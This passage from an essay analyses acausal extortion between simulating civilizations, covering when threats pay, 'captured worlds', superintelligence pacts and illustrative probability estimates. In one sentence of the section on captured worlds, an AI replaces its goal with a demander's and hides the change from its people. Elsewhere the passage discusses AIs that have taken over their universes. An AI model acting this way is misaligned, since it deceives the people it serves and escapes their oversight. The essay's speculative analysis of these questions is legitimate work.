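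Critch's proposal is about willing partners, and it's less clear that proofs could replace simulations in a threat, because a target that knows no copies of it exist has nothing to fear for itself. But if such a society existed, a demander could lose its place in it by threatening people. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a threatener gives up future trade with its victim and may put off others. Some threats would also offend far more agents than others would. Melting paperclips upsets only agents that care about paperclips, while many kinds of agent might object to torture. So the punishment that takes a simulator the least computing power may also lose it the most trade.

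Soares raised a similar objection to Matolcsi's offer. Even if a surviving civilization had enough resources to secure another's safety, he guessed that it would find better uses for them, because one large universe would be more than twice as enjoyable as two small ones. Matolcsi replied that many people do want to save the Earth in worlds where things went wrong, and that they could use their own share of resources without persuading anyone else. He thought that committing one-billionth of humanity's future resources would make a considerable difference.

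The same reply applies to threats. Even if almost everyone in a civilization thinks acausal extortion is cruel and wasteful, a single member with enough computing power and an unusual goal could still attempt it. To prevent this, the civilization would have to control what its members simulate.

### What naive agents do to everyone else

If demanders can pick out naive agents, everybody else is safe. A demander that runs a test copy and sees it refuse has no reason to continue. The naive agents lose whatever they hand over, but demanders never take hostages to pressure a neighbouring civilization that has a policy of refusing.

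If demanders can't tell naive agents from refusers, the naive agents make it worthwhile to threaten everyone. When 5 per cent of targets are naive, the demander punishes the copies of 19 refusers for every target it captures. Herley makes a similar point about spam, which arguably does many times more harm to the people who never buy anything than the spammers gain from those who do.

The harm to refusers begins suddenly. With the starting figures, demanders threaten nobody when the naive share is 4 per cent, but at 6 per cent it is profitable to threaten the whole population. If the naive agents alone are numerous enough to make threats profitable, the demanders would go ahead even if every UDT agent refused. A UDT agent facing only demanders of this kind should therefore comply, as it would if they punished regardless.

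A small minority of naive agents could therefore lead to the capture of a whole population. Suppose that 60 civilizations out of 1,000 are naive and the other 940 follow UDT. Demanders that can't tell them apart gain enough from the 60 to make threatening everyone worthwhile. The 940 then hand over their industry too, though they aren't naive, since their policy is the best one available to them. The demanders end up with 1,000 captured worlds and nobody to punish. If only 40 were naive, the others could keep every demander away by refusing.

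This result depends on how many demanders threaten everyone without testing them first. By the earlier calculation, a UDT agent should keep refusing as long as fewer than about a fifth of demanders do this. Such demanders may be rare, because one that can simulate its targets faithfully makes more money by testing them first. With 60 naive targets in 1,000, threatening everyone yields 1,240 if the rest refuse, while testing first yields about 5,930. Blind threats make sense mainly for demanders that can't test reliably or that hope to frighten the refusers into paying too.

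Refusers have few ways to protect themselves. They can't educate naive civilizations in other universes. But they may benefit from being varied if a demander has to design a separate demand for each kind of target. In one of Herley's examples, dividing the same victims among 20 kinds of attack reduces the number an attacker catches by a factor of 17, because each group is too sparse to be worth much effort.

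Targets could also threaten to retaliate. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. To profit from threatening strangers like Bob, she would then need 71 per cent of them to give in, up from a third. But an acausal target can retaliate only by simulating its demander and punishing the copy, which takes a lot of resources. Other civilizations may also be unable to tell its preparations from an extortionist's.

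A less aggressive defence is to adopt a surrogate goal, as Baumann recommends in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Suppose a civilization sincerely hated the sight of some harmless pattern. If it refused a demand, the demander could show the civilization's copies the pattern instead of torturing them, provided that the demander preferred exploiting this dislike to causing pain.

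## What captured worlds would look like and how common they might be

A captured world needn't look strange to its inhabitants. The paperclip-makers have warehouses full of paperclips, but a demander could want something that leaves fewer traces, such as more power for one species or party. In some kinds of capture, the agents would do little more than behave well.

### Who has to give in

If a demand falls on each person separately, capture would look like a religion. Households would learn from their neighbours that the simulators want a tenth of their income, and most would pay. If the demand falls on a government, the government could collect the tenth through taxes, and most citizens might never have heard of simulators. If a single machine makes the important decisions, nobody else has to believe in the simulators. The people who surrendered territory on their oracle's advice, for example,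 saw only a surprising forecast.

A world is easier to capture when fewer decision-makers have to agree. Suppose ten provinces share power, all ten have to consent, and each is 80 per cent likely to. If they decide independently, the chance that they all consent is about 11 per cent. A single machine that is just as easy to persuade has an 80 per cent chance of consenting. Real provinces would influence each other, so the gap would probably be smaller.

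A captured world can hand over a tenth of its industry. If its AI replaces its own goal with the demander's, the world hands over everything it would ever have made, and its people may notice nothing at first because the AI can hide the change.

Since the demander never sends a message, someone in the captured world has to work out what it wants, and that gives the interpreter great power. A council of philosophers that wanted cathedrals could announce that the simulators want cathedrals, and the world would build them. If the demander is imaginary, the world may be serving only the interpreters' wishes.

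### Rule by one demander

A world's agents might serve a single demander if they thought that one goal was much more common among simulators than any other, or that one simulator ran most of the copies.

Such a demander has no reason to stop at a tenth of industry. In the paperclip example, a civilization that takes the copies for granted expects to lose 45 units on average by refusing, so it will give up anything less than that. A demander that asks for 10 units could have demanded 44. If 10 units is a tenth of the civilization's industry, 44 is nearly half, and the demander could extract more by threatening a worse punishment. The civilization would keep its own way of life only where that helped production. People might still have holidays, because exhausted workers make fewer paperclips. If machines did all the work, the demander would have no such reason to leave the people anything.

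### Service to an average

Agents who can't tell which simulator is watching their world might try to please all of them at once. In his April Fools' essay on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines superintelligences doing something like this by agreement. He begins with two AIs that meet in space, one wanting paperclips and the other thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they merge into one AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Superintelligences in separate universes can't meet, but Alexander thinks each could estimate which others exist, work out how they would bargain, and replace its own values with the average.

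Strong members of this pact might give weak ones more than their bargaining power would get them. Alexander bases this on a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin, it lands heads, and God asks a man for $5. If it had landed tails, God would have given him $1,000,000, but only if God foresaw that he would pay after heads. Paying now gains the man nothing, but being willing to pay was the better policy before the toss. Similarly, a strong superintelligence might treat weak ones as it would want strong ones to treat it if it were weak. If every member reasons this way, the pact maximizes the total welfare of everyone willing to join, which is what utilitarians think morality requires.

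How much the members gain depends on how far their values overlap. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) gives an example in which each person gains 1 by spending resources on something that only they value. If they all spend those resources on something that everybody values, each of them gains 1,000. A superintelligence that wants only paperclips and one that wants only corkscrews have no such shared good, although they could still gain a little by using each material for whichever product it suits better.

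If a naive world adopts the average because it fears simulators, and nobody elsewhere is doing anything for its values, it has given up its own values and gotten nothing in return. Even a willing member might not like the result, because if most civilizations lose control to AIs with arbitrary goals, the average will consist largely of arbitrary goals.

One commenter on Critch's *Acausal normalcy* thought there was a single best compromise between everyone's values, and that anyone who departed from it would miss out on gains from trade. The commenter guessed that it would favour reducing suffering, because no moral philosophy they had read about generally opposed that. But a single best compromise requires agreement on who belongs to the pact and how much weight each member gets, and two AIs that accept different bargaining solutions would compute different compromises.

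Heinen (2022) argues in *Universes Out of Sync* that Alexander's pact is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or not. Heinen says a perfect simulation of a universe would itself be a real universe, and Alexander assumes that real universes can't communicate, so an AI couldn't observe its own simulation. If the simulation is imperfect, even a slight error will grow until the simulation no longer matches the original, and the AI has no way to check whether they match. A simple AI would also fall behind when simulating a more complex one. The pact's members would therefore have to agree on a limit to their complexity, and they could do that only if they could already trade acausally.

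The argument about perfect simulations is mistaken, because an AI that watches a simulation on its own computer is observing something in its own universe. It still has no access to the distant universe, however closely the simulation matches it. The argument about errors is better, because Alexander does suppose that superintelligences can know exactly what is happening elsewhere at each moment. However, an AI that has lost track of a civilization's history may still have a fair idea of which goals are common, and a pact based on averages needs only that. If members' estimates differ, they will adopt somewhat different averages, so there would be a family of similar pacts rather than the single godlike being Alexander describes.

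### Shared norms

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch suggests that civilizations could settle on norms, a looser arrangement than a pact, by reasoning about what civilizations in general would accept. He guesses that many of these norms would concern respect for boundaries, such as getting a civilization's consent before interfering with it.

His *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) offers a way to find such norms. It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who can't communicate can still coordinate on an obvious choice. Two friends who have to meet in Paris, with no agreed time or place, will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch imagines asking a vast range of civilizations whether stealing is good or bad, when all of them know they are trying to give the same answer. A short argument for "bad" is that any group that makes plans needs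 to know what resources it will have. Describing a working civilization that openly regards stealing as good is much harder, because its members would have to devote so much effort to guarding their things. Civilizations that notice this difference will expect others to notice it too, so they will converge on "bad".

By similar reasoning, Critch is fairly sure the common answer would condemn threatening another civilization in order to take over its resources. An acausal threat to make paperclips seems to fall under this norm. But he distinguishes recognizing a norm from endorsing or obeying it, and he expects violent invasions do happen.

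A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* objected that the question about stealing combines two questions, because civilizations might agree that stealing from their own group is bad but that stealing from outsiders is good. Critch's essay accepts that some civilizations make this distinction, but holds that they could still recognize the answer to the general question. The objection matters more for acausal demands than for theft between neighbours, because a civilization in another universe is about as far outside one's group as anyone can be.

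A world that follows such norms may be hard to distinguish from a decent world that has never thought about distant civilizations, because people in both keep their promises and trade fairly. The first world is captured only if its main reason for following the norms is to satisfy distant civilizations, and its people are naive only if they lose by doing so.

### Demands for kindness

Mortals only have to be good people to earn the afterlife that Alexander's superintelligences may offer. A world captured by such a demand might be better than it would otherwise have been, even by its own standards.

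*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations motivates strong agents to protect weak agents* (2025) proposes that future people run simulations whose rulers falsely believe they have absolute power. In one example, the rulers are old women who have mastered magic. The simulators edit the women's minds so that they find nothing suspicious about a world with magic, and replace anyone the women decide to torture with an actor. Rulers who spare something for the weak get control of resources in the simulators' world, while the others become ordinary citizens there. The purpose is to give an AI that has taken over its universe a slight reason to think it might be in such a test itself.

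In the essay, this is meant to persuade the AI to spend 0.0000001 per cent of its universe on being kind to humans. That is ten trillion stars, using the essay's figure of 10²² stars in total. An AI that put the chance of a test at one in a million would need a reward at least a million times what it gave up, or about a thousandth of a universe like its own.

In the discussion under the essay, Matolcsi doubted that an AI could work out what such simulators wanted, such as whether they cared about rocks or about beings that don't exist yet. An AI could usually start with the simplest guess, but it can't rely on that if it suspects simulators of tampering with its grasp of logic. The essay's author replied that the AI could be kind to all weaker agents, since there is plenty of room. Matolcsi agreed that such trades were eventually worth trying, but saw a decent chance that they wouldn't work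 at all. He would begin with civilizations whose histories had split from ours recently, because their values are easier to guess.

### Why threats could outlast promises

An obedient world can check whether a promise comes true. Suppose a civilization is 90 per cent sure that it is a copy, and believes that each year the simulators have a 10 per cent chance of giving an obedient copy some unmistakable gift. Each year without a gift is evidence that it isn't a copy, and after 21 such years its confidence that it is one falls below 50 per cent. If it believes in a threat instead, it expects nothing to happen as long as it obeys, whether it is a copy or not. It would therefore still be 90 per cent sure, and still obeying, after a thousand years in which nothing happened.

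*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* points out that people can't learn the consequences of things they don't do unless they experiment. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) ask which false beliefs would survive among rational people who live long and care about the future. One of their examples is the belief that lightning strikes criminals. The other comes from the Code of Hammurabi, a set of ancient Babylonian laws, under which a man accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser got his house. If he escaped unhurt, he got the accuser's house and the accuser was put to death. The law seems to rest on the belief that guilty people are more likely to drown than innocent ones.

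According to *Superstition and Rational Learning*, the belief about lightning can't last, but the belief about the river can. Young people have many years to profit from the truth about lightning, so they commit a few crimes to test the belief, find that lightning strikes them no more often than anyone else, and carry on. In the case of the river, young criminals find that witnesses accuse them and that the river often drowns the accused, so they learn to avoid crime. Witnesses could discover that the river drowns innocent people just as often, but only by making a false accusation. Since there are few crimes, witnesses seldom get to accuse anyone and would have little use for the knowledge.

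The paperclip figures show why the number of opportunities matters. Suppose a woman has to pay 10 units a year for 40 years, and thinks it 90 per cent likely that the simulators will take 50 units from her in any year she refuses. If she refuses once and the threat is real, she is 40 units worse off than if she had paid. If the threat is empty, she never has to pay again and saves 400. On average she gains 0.1 × 400 − 0.9 × 40 = 4 units, so she should refuse once to test the threat. If she had to pay only four times, her average gain from the test would be 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 40 = −32 units, so she should keep paying.

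A demand that each person must meet every year is therefore likely to fail in the same way as the belief about lightning. In an unsimulated world, somebody will skip a year and nothing will happen. A threat to punish the whole civilization once and irreversibly is more durable, because nobody can test it alone and a civilization that tested it would find out too late if it was real.

Threats also last longer if officials punish people who don't comply. Citizens who refuse do go to prison, so only the officials need to believe in the simulators. The officials could test that belief by letting someone off, but they seldom have the opportunity when nearly everyone complies, much like Hammurabi's accusers.

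More accurate beliefs may not spread even if somebody adopts them. Fudenberg and Lanzani's *Which misspecifications persist?* (2023) presents an evolutionary model in which a mistaken view of the world can survive competition from one that fits the evidence better, if the people who adopt the better view do worse as a result. For example, a citizen who correctly concludes that there are no simulators, stops complying and goes to prison will probably persuade few others.

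Some promises are as hard to test as threats. If the reward comes only after death, as in Alexander's essay, nobody alive can tell whether it arrives.

### Multiplying the chances

Five things have to happen for a real demander to capture a world through the world's own naivety, and the chance of capture is the product of their probabilities. Each probability in the table assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened. The figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them.

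| Event | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The world becomes able to model demanders | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Naive agents control it | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| They don't correct themselves in time | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Somebody targets them | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Rival demands don't cancel out | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **All five** | **0.001%** | **3.75%** |

The low estimate is one captured world in 100,000, and the high estimate is about one in 27. They differ by a factor of 3,750, of which the chance of being targeted accounts for a factor of 50. The evidence on that chance is also the weakest, because nobody has ever observed a demander, while people can run experiments on how humans and machines respond to threats.

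These figures leave out worlds that obey imaginary demanders. If every uncorrected naive world invented a demander, the low estimate would rise to 0.1 per cent and the high one to 7.5 per cent. The figure in the first row might also need to be higher, since a world can invent a demander before it can model a real one.

### How the chances depend on each other

In the low estimate, naive agents control 20 per cent of the worlds that can model demanders, and 10 per cent of those worlds fail to correct themselves. The naive share is therefore 2 per cent, below the break-even share of 4.8 per cent in the starting case for demanders. A demander that threatened 1,000 such worlds would gain 2,000 units from the 20 naive ones, but use 1,000 on simulation and 3,920 on punishing the rest. It would do better not to make the threats, so the chance of being targeted might be close to zero instead of 1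 per cent. This reasoning doesn't apply to demanders that can test a faithful copy before making their threats, or to those that enjoy making threats even at a loss.

The high estimate has the opposite problem. Its naive share is 30 per cent, so threatening 1,000 worlds would gain 30,000 units and use only 3,800. If demanders exist, they would have good reason to target more than half of these worlds. Many non-naive worlds might then give in too, since refusing is no longer the best policy when enough demanders threaten everybody regardless. If all of them did, the captured share would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, and most captured worlds would not be naive.

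Rivalry raises the break-even share, so it also affects whether demanders start. If each demander punishes only the worlds that obey nobody, a naive share of 30 per cent can support at most seven equal rivals. If each also punishes the worlds that obey a rival, the maximum falls to six.

The first two rows may also be linked, because the cleverest worlds are the most likely to model demanders and may be the least likely to be naive. Suppose naive agents control 20 per cent of worlds, but only a tenth of those worlds learn to model demanders. The first two rows then multiply to 0.02, compared with 0.1 in the low estimate.

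For somebody who is unsure which estimate to believe and gives each equal weight, the expected share of captured worlds is about 1.9 per cent, nearly all of it from the high estimate. Averaging each row first and then multiplying the averages gives only 0.46 per cent, which is too low because it doesn't account for the possibility that all the chances are high together.

### Davidson and Dai on acausal trade

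The chance of being targeted depends partly on how many civilizations deal with distant ones. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and Wei Dai discussed this in 2026 under Davidson's post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*. They focused more on trade than on threats, and neither gave a figure for how common such dealings are.

Davidson thinks our world is just what an acausal trader would want to simulate, because we will soon be able to make binding deals. Even a simulation run for entertainment would show who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade. Its owner could sell this information to nearby traders.

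Demanders would need fewer resources if they could also use other people's simulations. But in the starting case for demanders, most of the resources go to punishment, so getting the simulations without using any resources would lower the break-even share only from 4.8 to 3.8 per cent. One commenter doubted that information from these simulations would be worth much, because entertainers might run an event ten times and keep the most entertaining result.

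Dai replied that we can't yet be sure acausal trade happens, because every decision theory we have to derive it from seems to have serious flaws. Even if it does happen, whoever is simulating us might not follow a theory that recommends it, might not want anything we have, or might find the transaction costs too high.

Davidson thought that somebody could be confident about acausal trade without solving decision theory, just as people know murder is wrong without solving ethics. He pointed out that even CDT agents can trade through simulations, and that EDT and UDT both seem at first sight to support acausal trade. It would be enough for some powerful agents to follow any of these theories. He could imagine threats making most civilizations avoid acausal trade, but found it hard to see all of them doing so.

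Dai wouldn't trust anyone who claimed to have surveyed all the plausible decision theories. He said that for the first half-century of the field, nobody thought updatelessness might be worth investigating. He also thought people are bad at finding flaws in their favourite philosophical ideas, and gave Objectivism and Communism as examples.

Dai's most specific argument was about free-riding. There are too many civilizations to simulate all of them, so a trader can only simulate a sample and use the statistics to decide how to trade. Any one civilization could then benefit from what others do for civilizations like it without doing anything in return, since hardly any traders would be simulating it in particular. If enough civilizations did this, trade might collapse.

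Davidson answered that if every civilization simulates a million others, each should have a million others simulating it. Each could adopt a policy of rewarding only the simulated civilizations that it sees rewarding the ones they simulate. He thought this arrangement would be stable once it existed, but wasn't sure that civilizations could reach it.

His arithmetic works if civilizations choose their targets at random from those that exist. If each ran only one simulation, about 37 per cent of civilizations would go unwatched, but with a million each, almost none would. But a simulator can't easily tell which imaginable civilizations exist. If most of its simulations are of civilizations that don't exist, the real ones may have very few others watching them.

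Free-riding could also reduce the number of threats. If targets respond only to their general impression of what demanders do, one demander's simulations and punishments will hardly affect how targets respond. Each demander would then prefer to leave the simulating and punishing to others, and the threats might stop. Davidson's solution could in principle help demanders as well, if they rewarded only those who did their share of punishing.

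### How to count worlds

The captured share also depends on whether simulated worlds count. In the low estimate, one original world in 100,000 is captured. If its demander makes 1,000 copies of that world and no copies of the others, the copies are captured too, and captured worlds make up about 1 per cent of the total. An agent estimating the chance that it lives in a captured world may care about this figure. Someone asking what happens to most of the resources in existence would do better to leave the copies out, because they control very little.

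Weighting worlds by their resources favours those that last long enough to spread widely, which are also the most likely to be able to model demanders. If the half of all worlds that can model demanders control 1,000 units each and the rest control one each, then in the high estimate, where 3.75 per cent of all worlds give in, those worlds hold about 7.5 per cent of all resources. Demanders might raise this share further by choosing rich targets, which have more to hand over. But richer worlds may also reason better, which would lower it.

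The differences in resources could be much larger. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai thinks it likely that if all mathematically possible universes exist, there are many simulations of ours, some of them in universes with far more computing power. If universes differ that much, the share of resources captured depends almost entirely on what happens in the few richest, no matter how many ordinary worlds give in.

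Alexander's essay instead weights universes by simplicity, assuming that every logically coherent universe exists but that simpler ones in some sense exist more. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds in simple universes and a million in universes whose laws take ten more bits to describe. If each extra bit halves a world's weight, as in the universal prior, the 1,000 worlds together weigh slightly more than the million. If 5 per cent of the simple worlds and none of the others are captured, captured worlds make up 0.005 per cent of the total by number but 2.5 per cent by weight. Simple worlds may also be easier to capture, because a demander has fewer details to guess.

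Estimating what share of worlds are captured may require choosing how to weight them. If there are infinitely many worlds, there may be infinitely many of both captured and uncaptured ones, so counting them gives no definite share. But the case for weighting by simplicity assumes that universes are mathematical objects. Heinen objects that this would make consciousness mathematical too, and that nobody understands consciousness well enough to claim that.
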